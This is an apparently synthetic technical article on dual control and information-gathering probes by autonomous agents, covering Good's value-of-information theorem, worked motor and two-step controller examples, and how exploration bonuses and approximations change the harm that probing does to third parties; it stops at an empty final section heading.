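# Information-gathering actions as a source of side effects in autonomous agents

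## How acting to learn can cause harm

An information-gathering action, or probe, is an action that an agent chooses at least partly to learn from its result. For example, an automatic controller may have to hold a motor at a set speed without knowing how strongly the motor responds to voltage. It can raise the voltage briefly, measure the speed, and work out what voltage to use from then on. But raising the voltage also pushes the motor off its target speed for a while, wears the bearings slightly, and may break a cracked coupling on the shaft.

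An "agent" here is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to serve an objective, such as a motor controller, a robot or an AI model that browses the web. The objective is a formula or instruction that scores outcomes, and it seldom covers everything people care about. A side effect is a change the agent causes that matters to someone but is missing from the objective. If the controller's objective includes only speed, the broken coupling is a side effect of the jolt.

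### Probing, caution and passive learning

*A Continuous Time Formulation of Stochastic Dual Control* (Péron, Baker and colleagues, 2020) studies a very small version of the problem. A controller must keep a quantity x near zero while random noise pushes it about. A positive input u drives x either up or down, and at the start both directions are equally likely. The controller measures x exactly but has to infer the direction from how x moves. Péron and colleagues therefore add another quantity, y, which is the controller's current probability that positive inputs drive x up and begins at one half. A probability like this, which the agent treats as part of the state it controls, is a belief state.

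In this problem, y changes only when the controller acts. When u is zero, both hypotheses predict the same random drift, so y stays at one half however long the controller observes. When u is nonzero, the controller learns at an average rate proportional to u², so doubling the input makes learning four times as fast at first. But a strong push in the wrong direction also moves x away from zero, and the objective penalizes both x² and u².

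Passive learning means updating beliefs from whatever happens, without choosing actions for what they reveal. Many adaptive controllers learn this way by following certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current best estimate were true and revising it as measurements come in. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, calls this "accidental" learning and contrasts it with "deliberate" learning. Accidental learning can be enough when ordinary work disturbs the machine anyway. In Péron and colleagues' problem, it can fail completely. When y = ½, any push has zero average effect on x, so a controller that weighs only immediate effects leaves u at zero and never learns which way its input works.

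Caution, which means acting less strongly because the action's effect is uncertain, often conflicts with probing, which means acting to learn about the system. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) split a controller's expected cost into separate terms for caution and probing. In their example of a system whose response to input is unknown, a larger first input raises the caution term because its result is more uncertain, but lowers the probing term because it improves later estimates.

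An agent that never probes is not necessarily safe. Klenske and Hennig (2015) note in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that controllers that act as if their current estimate were correct often overshoot badly at the beginning, when the estimate is poor. Some probes also don't disturb what they investigate. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives the examples of walking closer to a sign and switching on a light before searching a room. These actions change how well the agent will know the sign or the room's contents without changing either. Control theorists use the term "dual effect" for an action's influence on future uncertainty in addition to any influence on the state itself.

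### Feldbaum and the origin of dual control

The Moscow control engineer Alexander Feldbaum named dual control in four papers published in *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* between September 1960 and February 1961. In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), he compared the basic problems of communication theory with those of automatic control and posed the task of designing a statistically optimal dual controller. He derived the general form of the solution in *Dual control theory. II* (1960). *Theory of dual control* (1961) works through two cases, a system that stabilises a linear process and a system that searches for the lowest point of a parabolic response. *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extends the method to processes with memory. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), Feldbaum described the controller as combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive actions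 that bring the machine to the required state.

Dual control means controlling a system while learning its unknown properties, and weighing each action's effects on both control and learning. Feldbaum's approach solves the problem in principle by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision to the first, but the calculation is usually infeasible in practice. Klenske and Hennig treat dual control as the same idea that machine-learning researchers now call Bayesian reinforcement learning.

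### The value of free information

The case for looking before acting rests on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967: an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses than by choosing at once. Expected utility is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the argument back through Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that experiment A is at least as useful as experiment B in every decision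 problem exactly when someone could reproduce B's results by adding random noise to A's. Making no observation is the extreme case, in which B is only noise.

The proof takes a few lines, here in much the form that Skyrms gives it in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let P(s) be the agent's probability that the world is in state s, U(a, s) the utility of action a in that state, and P(e | s) the probability that the observation gives result e when the state is s. Define

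g(a, e) = Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) U(a, s),

which is the share of action a's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is e. An agent that chooses at once has to take one action for all results, and its expected utility is

maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e).

An agent that looks first can suit its action to the result, and its expected utility is

Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e).

An agent that observes before acting can choose the best action for each result, and that action does at least as well as one fixed in advance. Averaged over the possible results, deciding after the observation therefore does at least as well as deciding before it. The two are equal only if a single action is best whatever the result. The difference in expected utility between them is called the value of information.

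In the motor example, suppose the coupling is sound with probability 0.6 and cracked with probability 0.4. Running at full speed has a utility of 10 if the coupling is sound and −20 if it is cracked. Half speed has a utility of 2 either way. Without further information, full speed has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the controller should choose half speed.

Now suppose the shaft has a sensor that the controller can read without penalty. The sensor reads "good" 90% of the time when the coupling is sound and 20% of the time when it is cracked. The middle columns of the table show g(a, e) from the proof.

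| Reading | Probability | Full speed | Half speed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.62 | 0.54 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 3.80 | 0.62 × 2 = 1.24 | Full speed |
| Bad | 0.38 | 0.06 × 10 − 0.32 × 20 = −5.80 | 0.38 × 2 = 0.76 | Half speed |

Reading the sensor first gives 3.80 + 0.76 = 4.56. The reading is worth 4.56 − 2 = 2.56, even though it is sometimes wrong.

### Three routes to harm

This argument depends on a strict meaning of "free". Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, say that looking must take no money or time, forgo no other opportunity, and not affect any event on which the success of the available actions depends. Skyrms adds that the same actions must still be available afterwards, with the same consequences. For an agent acting in the world, a free observation must therefore also leave things as they were and change nobody else's behaviour. Reading a sensor nearly meets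 these conditions, but jolting the motor does not.

**Damage by the experiment.** Suppose there is no sensor, and the controller can get the same information only by briefly overloading the motor, which wears the bearings. If the wear reduces the payoff by 1, testing first is worth 3.56, which is still better than running at half speed. If it reduces the payoff by 3, testing is worth 1.56 and the controller should not test. Bitmead (2025) makes the same point about industrial practice in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*: informative data are often rare and laborious to produce, so engineers have to weigh the cost of an experiment against its likely benefit. A gentler test usually does less damage but also reveals less.

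A test can cause harm that cannot be undone. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, he is certain the match is dry because he lit it earlier to check, but it can't be lit again. In the motor example, suppose the overload test snaps a cracked coupling, at a loss of 20, and leaves a sound one unharmed. The test is now perfectly accurate, but its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, the same as running at full speed without testing and 4 worse than running at half speed without testing. If nobody can replace the broken coupling, the agent is in a trap, a state from which it cannot return to the states it could reach before. Klenske and Hennig see the danger as greatest in a single ongoing trial, where nobody resets the system after a failed experiment and the controller must explore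 carefully to avoid disaster.

**Whoever is under observation may react.** An operator who hears the overload without knowing the reason for it may switch the motor off. The controller then cannot use the information it gained, and ends up with 0 instead of a possible 2. The reaction can also hurt the person who reacts. If a purchasing agent places and cancels orders to learn how fast a supplier delivers, the supplier is left with unsold goods it prepared for those orders.

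Another person's response can matter even when it comes before the observation. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines a choice between a black box and a white one, with the option of first looking out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the chooser to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. The chooser thinks each prediction equally likely, so without looking, the white box has an expected value of $1 and the black box 50 cents. After looking, the chooser becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box. The calculation assumes causal decision theory, which judges a choice by what it brings about. Looking changes the choice because it gives evidence about what the predictor did, whatever the weather, and a chooser who foresees this will choose not to look.

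The theorem also assumes that the observer is sure to draw the right conclusions from the result and act on them. Ahmed and Salow question this assumption with the example of an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in sixty directions. A glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. A bet costing 60 cents pays a dollar if the position is odd, and a similar bet pays if it is even. When the hand is at an odd position, two of the three remaining candidates are even, so the observer buys the even bet and loses. The reverse happens at even positions. An observer who looks therefore loses 60 cents every time, while one who doesn't look loses nothing. Ahmed and Salow concede that this account of what a glance reveals is open to dispute. The loss in their example falls on the observer, whereas a probe that breaks, uses up or provokes something can harm others.

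### Costs inside and outside the objective

Dual control can account for costs that the designer has written down. Tse calls excessive probing "expensive" because it raises the expected cost of running the system. In Bar-Shalom and Tse, the controller chooses the action with the lowest total of direct cost, caution and probing terms. In Péron and colleagues, a more informative action is worth taking only when the long-term benefit of learning outweighs the short-term loss. All three measure that loss by the controller's own objective. In Péron and colleagues' problem, the objective sums x² and u² until a fixed finishing time, so it doesn't count noise in the next building or a bearing that fails the day after.

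In the motor example, suppose the controller's objective assigns no penalty to the overload test, and the test is as informative as the sensor but does 5 units of harm, on the same scale, to a neighbour's equipment. The controller values testing at 4.56 and leaving the motor alone at 2, so it runs the test. Counting the harm to the neighbour, the test is worth −0.44. Any uncounted harm above 2.56 makes testing worse than leaving the motor alone. Better optimisation would not help, because the controller has already found the best action under its objective.

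If an agent's objective omits every downside of a probe, Good's theorem implies that the agent has a reason to run the probe whenever the result might improve its decision, however slightly, and no reason not to.

The obvious remedy is to include the neighbour's loss in the objective. The controller would then avoid the overload, and the harm would be an ordinary loss of the kind that Feldbaum's theory handles. Whether something is a side effect therefore depends partly on the objective. A broken coupling, for example, is a side effect for a controller that tracks only speed, but not for one whose objective includes repair costs. But a designer can include only the harms that he or she foresees. The less anyone knows about a machine or a group of people, the more an agent may gain by experimenting on them, and the harder it is to list beforehand what the experiment might do. Forbidding all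 probes would rule out harmless ones too. In the motor example, this would lose the 2.56 that a harmless sensor reading is worth, because the controller would stay at half speed even when a good reading would have justified full speed.

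## Exact results: when an optimal controller disturbs a system to learn about it

An optimal controller performs as well as possible on average, judged by its own objective and its starting beliefs about the system. For a few simple systems, mathematicians can calculate exactly what it does, including how strongly it disturbs the system to learn about it. If these disturbances do more harm than good on average, the problem is the controller's objective, as in the motor example, or its starting beliefs.

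### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The dynamic programming in Feldbaum's approach rests on the Bellman equation, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Let s be the system's physical state together with the controller's belief state. Let c(s, u) be the expected cost of input u at the current step, and Jₖ(s) the lowest expected cost from step k to the end. Then

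Jₖ(s) = minᵤ { c(s, u) + E[Jₖ₊₁(s′)] },

where s′ is the value of s after the next measurement and E averages over the measurements the controller might get. At the last step there is no later cost, so the controller only has to minimise c, and it works backwards from there.

The input changes the first term, which is the cost of the current step, and it changes the second through s′, which includes what the controller will know. A probe is worthwhile when it adds less to the first term than it takes off the second. The equation does not reward knowledge for its own sake, so an optimal controller seeks only information that will improve a later action.

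Including beliefs in the state makes the equation much harder to solve. Even for a system with one measured quantity and one unknown, the state consists of three numbers if the belief about the unknown is a bell curve: the quantity, the mean of the belief and its variance. Klenske and Hennig point out that this enlarged system is nonlinear even when the original system is linear, because the rule for updating beliefs is nonlinear.

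### Certainty-equivalent and cautious control

Klenske and Hennig illustrate the difficulty with what they call perhaps the simplest possible example:

x′ = ax + bu + noise.

The controller's target for x is zero. The value of a is known, but b, the strength of the input's effect, is not. A normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² describes the controller's uncertainty about b. The noise has variance Q. Each step adds a penalty of x′² + Uu², where U sets the penalty for using the input.

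A certainty-equivalent controller treats μ as the true value of b, which gives

u = −aμx / (U + μ²).

A cautious controller averages the cost over all the values b might have. The expected square of ax + bu is (ax + μu)² + σ²u², so uncertainty works like an extra charge on the input, and the best choice becomes

u = −aμx / (U + μ² + σ²).

After either controller measures x′, the variance of its belief about b falls from σ² to

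σ²Q / (Q + u²σ²).

A larger input leaves less uncertainty. Suppose that a, μ, U and Q are all 1, that x is 10, and that the controller knows very little about b, with σ² = 10,000. The formulas then give these results:

| Controller | Input | Expected x′² | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | −5 | 250,026 | 0.04 |
| Cautious | −0.001 | 101 | 9,901 |
| None (zero input) | 0 | 101 | 10,000 |

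The certainty-equivalent controller accidentally learns b almost perfectly in one step, but it typically throws x about 500 units off target. The cautious controller does no damage but learns almost nothing. Control theorists call this second failure turn-off, in which uncertainty makes the controller act too little to reduce that uncertainty.

Klenske and Hennig's claim that a system in this condition will never learn or act is too strong for these numbers. Even the tiny cautious input shifts the estimate of b, typically by about 10 in either direction and mostly because of noise. The next cautious input then grows in proportion to the new estimate. The turn-off is permanent if the mean is exactly zero, as it is at even odds in Péron and colleagues' problem.

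Turn-off is optimal when only one step remains. The cautious law minimises the expected cost of a single step, so by the Bellman equation it is also optimal for the final step of any longer problem. The controller has no later step in which to use what it learns, so probing can help only when the horizon is at least two steps.

Even with two steps, the best second input depends on the updated mean and variance, which depend on the first input, the noise and the true b. Klenske and Hennig found no closed formula for the resulting average cost, so they estimated it by drawing many random values of b and the noise. The estimated cost was lowest at two values of the first input, one on each side of zero, so in that belief state the optimal controller should push the system.

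### A two-step example with an omitted harm

The difficulty comes largely from the bell curves. Here is an invented example that has an exact answer, because its noise has fixed limits. Let

x′ = x + bu + noise,

where b is +1 or −1 with equal odds and the noise is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The controller starts exactly on target, at x₀ = 0. It acts twice and pays x₁² + x₂², with no charge for the inputs themselves.

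Suppose the first input u is between 0 and 1. Then x₁ lies between u − 1 and u + 1 if b is +1, and between −u − 1 and 1 − u if b is −1. These ranges overlap from u − 1 to 1 − u. With probability u, the measurement falls outside the overlap and determines b. Otherwise, it is equally likely under both values of b and leaves the odds even.

A controller that has learned b can cancel x₁ completely at the second step, and then pays only for the new noise, whose average square is 1/3. If the odds are still even, any second input u₂ adds u₂² to the expected cost and takes nothing off it. The controller does best to leave x₁ uncorrected. The total expected cost is therefore

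u² + 2/3 + (1 − u)³/3.

The first term is the disturbance from the probe. The 2/3 is noise that no controller could avoid, and the last term is the cost of being unable to correct x₁. The total is lowest when 2u = (1 − u)², which gives u = 2 − √3, or about 0.268. The expected cost is then 0.869, compared with 1 for a controller that does nothing at the first step.

A controller that is already on target does best by pushing itself off target. This push reveals the direction only about 27% of the time. A controller that knew b from the start would have a loss of 0.667. This controller's loss stays well above that, because a stronger push would add more loss than the extra information would save.

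Suppose the first push also does 3u² of harm to a third party, measured on the same scale. If the objective omits this harm, the controller still chooses u = 0.268, which does 0.215 of harm. Including that harm, the total is 1.085, which is worse than the total of 1 from idling.

If the objective includes the harm, the best push satisfies 8u = (1 − u)² and shrinks to 0.101, giving a total of 0.950. A rule against all probing would give a total of 1, which is better than the probe chosen without counting its harm but worse than the smaller probe. Impact measures, which penalise changes to the world in general, are one way to try to account for harms that the designer has not foreseen.

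### When uncertainty gives no reason to probe

Some controllers have nothing to gain from probing, even under great uncertainty. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) set out to identify them in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*. They distinguish a feedback policy, which responds to the measurements it already has, from a closed-loop policy, which also plans for future measurements. Only a closed-loop policy can be what they call actively adaptive, and only when its inputs have a dual effect.

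Their main theorem covers linear systems with costs that are squares of the state and the input. As Corva restates it, certainty equivalence is optimal in these systems if and only if the inputs have no dual effect of second order, meaning that the expected squared error of the controller's estimate, given its measurements, does not depend on past inputs.

A cart with a well-understood motor and a noisy position sensor meets this condition. The controller's estimate of the cart's position may be quite uncertain, but a push shifts the cart and the estimate by the same known amount, so the error doesn't change. Since no push can make the estimate better or worse, the controller may as well act on its best estimate.

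The condition can fail after a small change. In a numerical example of Corva's, an agent predicts its position with a variance of 2 and then takes a measurement. If the sensor's noise variance is always 1, the remaining variance is 2/3 whether the agent stays at 0 or moves to 2. If the noise variance is 1 + x² at position x, the sensor gets worse away from zero, so where the agent goes affects how much it will know. Staying at 0 still leaves a variance of 2/3, but moving to 2 leaves 10/7, more than twice as much.

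One direction of the 1974 theorem holds, since the absence of a dual effect guarantees that certainty equivalence is optimal, but the converse is false. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in the proof of the converse and gave a counterexample in which inputs change the accuracy of the estimate but certainty equivalence is still optimal. They also gave a weaker condition that guarantees certainty equivalence is optimal. A controller may therefore be able to learn by disturbing a system but have no reason to do so.

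The Bellman equation helps to explain when an optimal controller disturbs a system to learn about it. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a controller that tries to match its input u to an unknown number θ. Each measurement is θu plus noise, so larger inputs reveal more about θ. The belief about θ has mean m and variance P. A certainty-equivalent controller treats m as the true value and sets u = m. This minimises the immediate cost, so the controller should choose a different input only if that lowers the cost of later steps.

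One of their examples takes the later cost to be m² + λP, where λ sets how much remaining uncertainty matters. A measurement lowers P by some amount and raises the expected value of m² by exactly the same amount, because the estimate is about to move. When λ = 1, the two changes cancel. The controller then has no reason to depart from u = m, although a larger input would teach it more. When λ is above 1 it should probe, and when λ is below 1 it should hold back. With m = 0.5 and P = 1, the formula that Wang and colleagues derive gives these inputs:

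| Weight on uncertainty (λ) | Best input | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | Probes |
| 1 | 0.50 | Same as certainty equivalence |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | Avoids learning |

Under Good's theorem, free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off. The last row is consistent with this because Wang and colleagues allow any formula for the later cost, including one that no exact calculation would produce. In this matching task, a controller that calculated its later costs exactly could always ignore a measurement, so information could never raise those costs. The last row can arise when an engineer substitutes a rough formula for the exact cost, and such an approximation would make a controller avoid useful information.

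### Harder problems with explicit solutions

Few control problems that require probing have been solved exactly. Klenske and Hennig cite one of them, a simple system that Sternby solved in 1976. Engineers can use such cases as benchmarks to compare an approximate controller with the true optimum.

Later work has extended exact treatment to more problems. In *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty*, Cohen, Knochenhauer and Merkel (2023) consider a system that changes continuously, at a rate that depends on the input and on an unknown multiplier. They show that two extra numbers can summarise everything the controller has learned. They also prove that the lowest achievable cost is the only suitable solution of the continuous-time Bellman equation, and they construct controls that come arbitrarily close to that cost. They do not claim to reach it exactly, because earlier work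 on a special case suggests that an optimal control may not exist. In a stylised robotics example, their controller behaved very differently from a certainty-equivalent one.

All of these controllers minimise expected cost. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) considers the worst case instead. An imaginary opponent chooses the disturbances and the unknown effect of the input, within known limits, and the controller must keep its cost low whatever the opponent chooses. The effect can have either sign, so the direction in which the input pushes the system may be unknown. If the system is also unstable, no fixed linear controller can stabilise it in every case.

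At each step, Rantzer's controller uses its record of past states and inputs to compute the worst-case effect of its input. Once it has enough data, the worst case is a single effect that the system might have, and the controller acts as if that effect were the true one, without any randomness. Until then, the worst case is a blend of effects with opposite signs, which is not itself a possible system, and the controller draws its input at random. It chooses the average of the draw so that neither sign is worse than the other, and keeps the average square of the input above a minimum so that the input is strong enough to learn from.

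That minimum depends on the state, and it disappears where the system would settle well enough on its own. Rantzer's simulation shows this in a system with two directions of movement, one along which disturbances grow by about 10% a step and one along which they halve. The system started close to the direction in which disturbances halve. Exploring was not worthwhile there, so the controller did nothing for three steps and learned nothing about the unknown effect of its input. It then randomised the input for a single step and quickly learned the effect.

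Randomising helps here because the controller faces an opponent. It does not help in the averaging problem that Cohen and colleagues study, because when probabilities are given, a random draw among inputs can do no better on average than the best input in the draw.

Rantzer's result guarantees that the cost, defined as the expected weighted sum of squared states and inputs, stays below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance. It applies to systems with one input, and the controller must already know how the system behaves without any input. An earlier paper, *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones* (Rantzer, 2025), solved cases in which only the sign of the input's effect was unknown. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) gives an exact formula for the optimal cost in a class of systems with as many inputs as state variables.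 In these systems too, the controller adds a random component to its input when it needs to explore.

### What makes an optimal controller probe more

Changing one feature at a time in the two-step example shows what makes the controller probe. The table's harm column assumes that a push of size u does 3u² of harm to a third party. The controller's objective includes this harm only in the last row.

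| Version of the example | Best first input | Harm to third party |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.268 | 0.215 |
| Only one step | 0 | 0 |
| Second step counts ten times as much | 0.642 | 1.236 |
| Controller is 90% sure of the direction | 0.135 | 0.054 |
| Direction changes at random every step | 0 | 0 |
| Objective includes the harm | 0.101 | 0.031 |

With only one step, the controller has no later action to improve, so it does not probe. A longer horizon gives it more chances to use what it learns, but the benefit also depends on how much the later steps matter.

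Uncertainty makes a controller probe more only if the controller can reduce that uncertainty. A controller that already assigns 90% probability to one direction can correct most of its error without further evidence, and its best probe is half as large as in the original example. If b is drawn afresh at every step, the controller is as uncertain as in the original example, but it does not disturb the system because learning the first b would give it no information about the second.

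How much a controller should probe also depends on how much it learns from ordinary operation. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, compute an optimal policy for a version of the task of matching an input to an unknown number that has an unlimited horizon, with each step counting half as much as the one before. They replace the bell-curve noise with a simpler random variable and prove for this simplified model that the Bellman equation has a single solution within the relevant class of cost functions. The computed policy differs noticeably from certainty equivalence only where the estimate is close to zero and its variance is large. When the estimate is far from zero, certainty equivalence already produces a large input, and most of the learning is passive.

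Cheap probes encourage probing, and the cost of a probe usually rises with how much the controller wants to know. For a version of their steering problem that averages out the noise, Péron and colleagues derive a limit on the remaining doubt. Starting from even odds, the probability that the controller gives to the wrong direction is at most

0.5 / (1 + total of u² over time).

By this formula, a total of 9 reduces the doubt from 50% to 5%. The controller can apply an input of 1 for nine units of time or an input of 3 for one unit, and the penalty for the input is the same. Reducing the doubt to 0.5% takes a total of 99, so an optimal controller will often stop probing while it still has some doubt. If the objective leaves out a harm that probing causes, the penalty for each push is too low, and the controller probes more before it stops.

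Higher stakes increase both the harm from probing and the value of the information. When the second step counts ten times as much, the best probe in the two-step example more than doubles, and the harm to the third party grows almost sixfold. The probe is still better than doing nothing, with a total of 5.47 including the harm, compared with 7. A controller whose objective included the harm would still probe, but with a smaller push of 0.420, which would reduce the total to 5.02. Leaving the harm out of the objective therefore raises the total by about 0.44 when the stakes are high, compared with 0.13 in the original example, although the probe does more harm than good only in the original.

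## Approximations: which methods add, remove or exaggerate probing

Engineers can seldom solve the Bellman equation over beliefs, so most working controllers use an approximation. The choice of approximation affects how much a controller probes, so two controllers with the same objective and beliefs can disturb a system by very different amounts.

### Why the exact problem is intractable

In the Bellman equation, the average cost of an input depends on the best input at the next step, which depends on another average, and so on to the last step. Arcari, Hewing and Zeilinger (2019), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, attribute the difficulty of solving the equation to this alternation between averaging and optimizing. They note that exact solutions are practical only for very small problems with a limited set of states and actions.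 With ten possible inputs and ten possible measurements, each step multiplies the number of histories by 100, so five steps produce ten billion.

Continuous inputs and measurements make the averages hard to calculate. The averages involve ratios of polynomials, and Klenske and Hennig point out that the polynomials' degree rises with the length of the horizon. They got random sampling to work for two steps, but knew of no successful solution for longer horizons with continuous states.

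### Approximations that remove probing

The simplification that needs the least computation leaves out future learning, which removes deliberate probing. Certainty-equivalent control does this even when it plans a hundred steps ahead, because it treats its estimate as final. One-step cautious control does it by ignoring later steps, which can lead to turn-off. Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, warn that engineers cannot rely on certainty equivalence to stabilise a system when the uncertainty is large.

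### Implicit methods: approximating the value of learning

Implicit dual control approximates the Bellman equation, so the controller probes only when the information would lower its expected later costs. In explicit dual control, the designer adds probing through an extra signal or an extra term in the objective.

Edison Tse and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published an influential implicit method in 1973. As Klenske and Hennig describe it, the controller goes through three steps each time it chooses an input:

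1. It assumes that its estimates are exact and that there is no noise, and calculates the best path for the system. This is the nominal path.
2. It estimates the extra cost of straying from the nominal path because of noise and wrong estimates. It cannot know what future measurements will show, but it can predict how much they will reduce its uncertainty, which depends on the inputs.
3. It repeats these calculations for many values of the current input and applies the one with the lowest total cost.

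Bar-Shalom and Tse later divided this total into three parts:

expected cost ≈ deterministic term + caution term + probing term.

The deterministic term is the cost of the nominal path. The caution term is the cost of uncertainty that takes effect before the controller can respond, including the uncertain result of the current input and the noise that enters later. The probing term is the cost of the uncertainty that remains when the controller makes later decisions.

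The total cost in the two-step example with an unknown direction, u² + 2/3 + (1 − u)³/3, can be split exactly in this way. At even odds, the best estimate of b is zero, so the nominal path stays on target and the deterministic term is zero. The caution term is u² + 2/3, and the probing term is (1 − u)³/3. Raising the push u from 0 to the optimal 0.268 increases the caution term from 0.667 to 0.738 but cuts the probing term from 0.333 to 0.131. A controller that ignored the probing term would choose u = 0, because that minimizes the caution term.

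Arcari and colleagues use a scenario tree instead. The controller draws several random values for the unknown quantities and the noise, and computes the state each would lead to. At each of these states it updates its beliefs and draws again. It then chooses the inputs for all branches together, which replaces the alternating averages and minimums with one large optimisation. Because later inputs differ between branches, the calculation includes the benefit of responding to what a probe reveals.

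The tree grows quickly, reaching 1,000 branches after three steps with ten samples per step. Arcari and colleagues therefore divide the horizon into a short "dual" part, where beliefs change, and a longer "exploitation" part, where each branch keeps the beliefs it has reached. The controller's plan includes later use of information gathered in the dual part, but gives no value to learning after it. If an easier chance to experiment comes later, the controller could probe too early because its plan leaves that chance out.

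### Explicit methods: adding probing by hand

The simplest explicit method adds random noise to the input. This keeps the measurements informative, but it disturbs parts of the system that are already well modelled as well as those that aren't. Rantzer's controller also randomises, but only when exploration helps against the worst case.

*Sequential learning and control* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) replaces the noise with a sum of sine waves. The strength of each wave is chosen to keep the energy of the experiment low while making the model accurate enough for the controller that takes over afterwards. Before the experiment starts, the method gives a high-probability guarantee of how informative the data will be. The analysis assumes a very long experiment.

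Another approach adds information gain to the objective. *Dual Control with Active Learning using Gaussian Process Regression* (Alpcan, 2011) measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many possibilities are about equally likely. An action's information gain is the expected fall in entropy, and the controller weighs this gain against control performance. Alpcan suggests applying the method to social systems and economies, where the probes would act on people. Other researchers have used information gain to make robot cars probe human drivers.

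An exploration bonus works in a similar way. In Klenske and Hennig's version, the controller adds to its expected cost

τ × (total variance of the unknown quantities after the input),

where τ is a weight that the designer chooses. Inputs that reduce the variance therefore look cheaper.

### Why a bonus can reward useless information

The bonus depends on how much the controller will learn, whether or not any later decision uses it. In the two-step example, b starts with a variance of 1, and a push of size u reveals it with probability u, so the expected variance afterwards is 1 − u. A controller that considers only the immediate cost and the bonus minimises u² + τ(1 − u), apart from a constant, which gives u = τ/2. Setting τ to 0.536 reproduces the optimal push of 0.268.

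In the table, τ stays at 0.536 while the problem changes. As before, a push of size u does 3u² of harm to a third party, and neither controller's objective includes that harm.

| Version of the example | Optimal push | Push with bonus | Harm from optimal push | Harm with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Only one step | 0 | 0.268 | 0 | 0.215 |
| Direction changes at random every step | 0 | 0.268 | 0 | 0.215 |
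| Controller is 90% sure of the direction | 0.135 | 0.096 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| Second step counts ten times as much | 0.642 | 0.268 | 1.236 | 0.215 |

If there is only one step, or the direction keeps changing, the bonus makes the controller disturb the system for information it can never use. When the second step matters much more, the same bonus makes it probe too little. A designer could choose a new weight for each case, but finding the right one requires calculating what the information is worth, which designers use a bonus to avoid.

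Klenske and Hennig tested these differences in four simulated tasks. They compared a certainty-equivalent controller, the same controller with an exploration bonus, a dual controller based on Tse and Bar-Shalom's method, and a controller that knew the true values from the start. Each controller ran 50 times, with the same random seeds for all four. The table gives the average costs.

| Task | Knows the true values | Certainty-equivalent | With bonus | Approximate dual |
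|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown, two steps | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Free period before a hard task | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| One relevant and one irrelevant unknown | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Knowledge that stops being useful | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

The last three tasks involve a cart on a rail with an unknown, varying slope. In the free-period task, the controller first has to hold the cart still with high precision. For several steps after that, the cart's position does not matter. The cart then has to move to one side and later to the other, with heavy penalties for errors. The certainty-equivalent controller learned little while the cart stood still, so it had a poor model when the cart had to move. The controller with the bonus explored from the beginning, when movement was penalized. The dual controller waited for the free period and then explored aggressively.

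In the third task, the cart's route crosses only one of two unknown slopes. The bonus was the same for learning about either slope, so the controller with the bonus sometimes investigated the slope the cart would never reach. The dual controller ignored that slope.

The difference was largest in the fourth task. The controllers allowed for drift in the slopes, so their uncertainty about a slope grew whenever they weren't measuring it. The cart had to pass one feature of the rail and then stay at a second. With the bonus, the cart kept leaving the second feature to reduce the growing uncertainty about the first. This raised the average cost to more than fifty times that of the dual controller.

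These tasks show how a bonus can go wrong, but not how often it does. Klenske and Hennig designed them to bring out differences in behaviour. The result also depends on τ, since a small enough bonus would bring the cost in the fourth task close to the certainty-equivalent controller's 1.76. In the last two tasks, the dual controller's advantage over certainty equivalence was also small compared with the variation between runs.

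### Targeted exploration against random noise

Umenberger and Schön compared targeted exploration with random noise in a larger test. They simulated a linear system with two state variables and two inputs. The controllers started with data from ten experiments of six steps each, then ran for 100 steps, gathering data in the first period and using an updated model in the second.

The nominal controller did not explore deliberately. In the first period, the dual controller chose inputs to reduce uncertainty about the quantities that mattered most for control in the second period. A third controller added undirected random noise to the nominal controller's inputs, at a level intended to match the dual controller's exploration cost. All three were designed to keep the system stable for every model consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level.

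Over 1,000 runs, the dual controller had the lowest total cost. The controller with added noise did slightly better in the second period, but over 100 steps its exploration added more cost than it saved, at least in the one system tested.

### Why simple noise can be enough over long horizons

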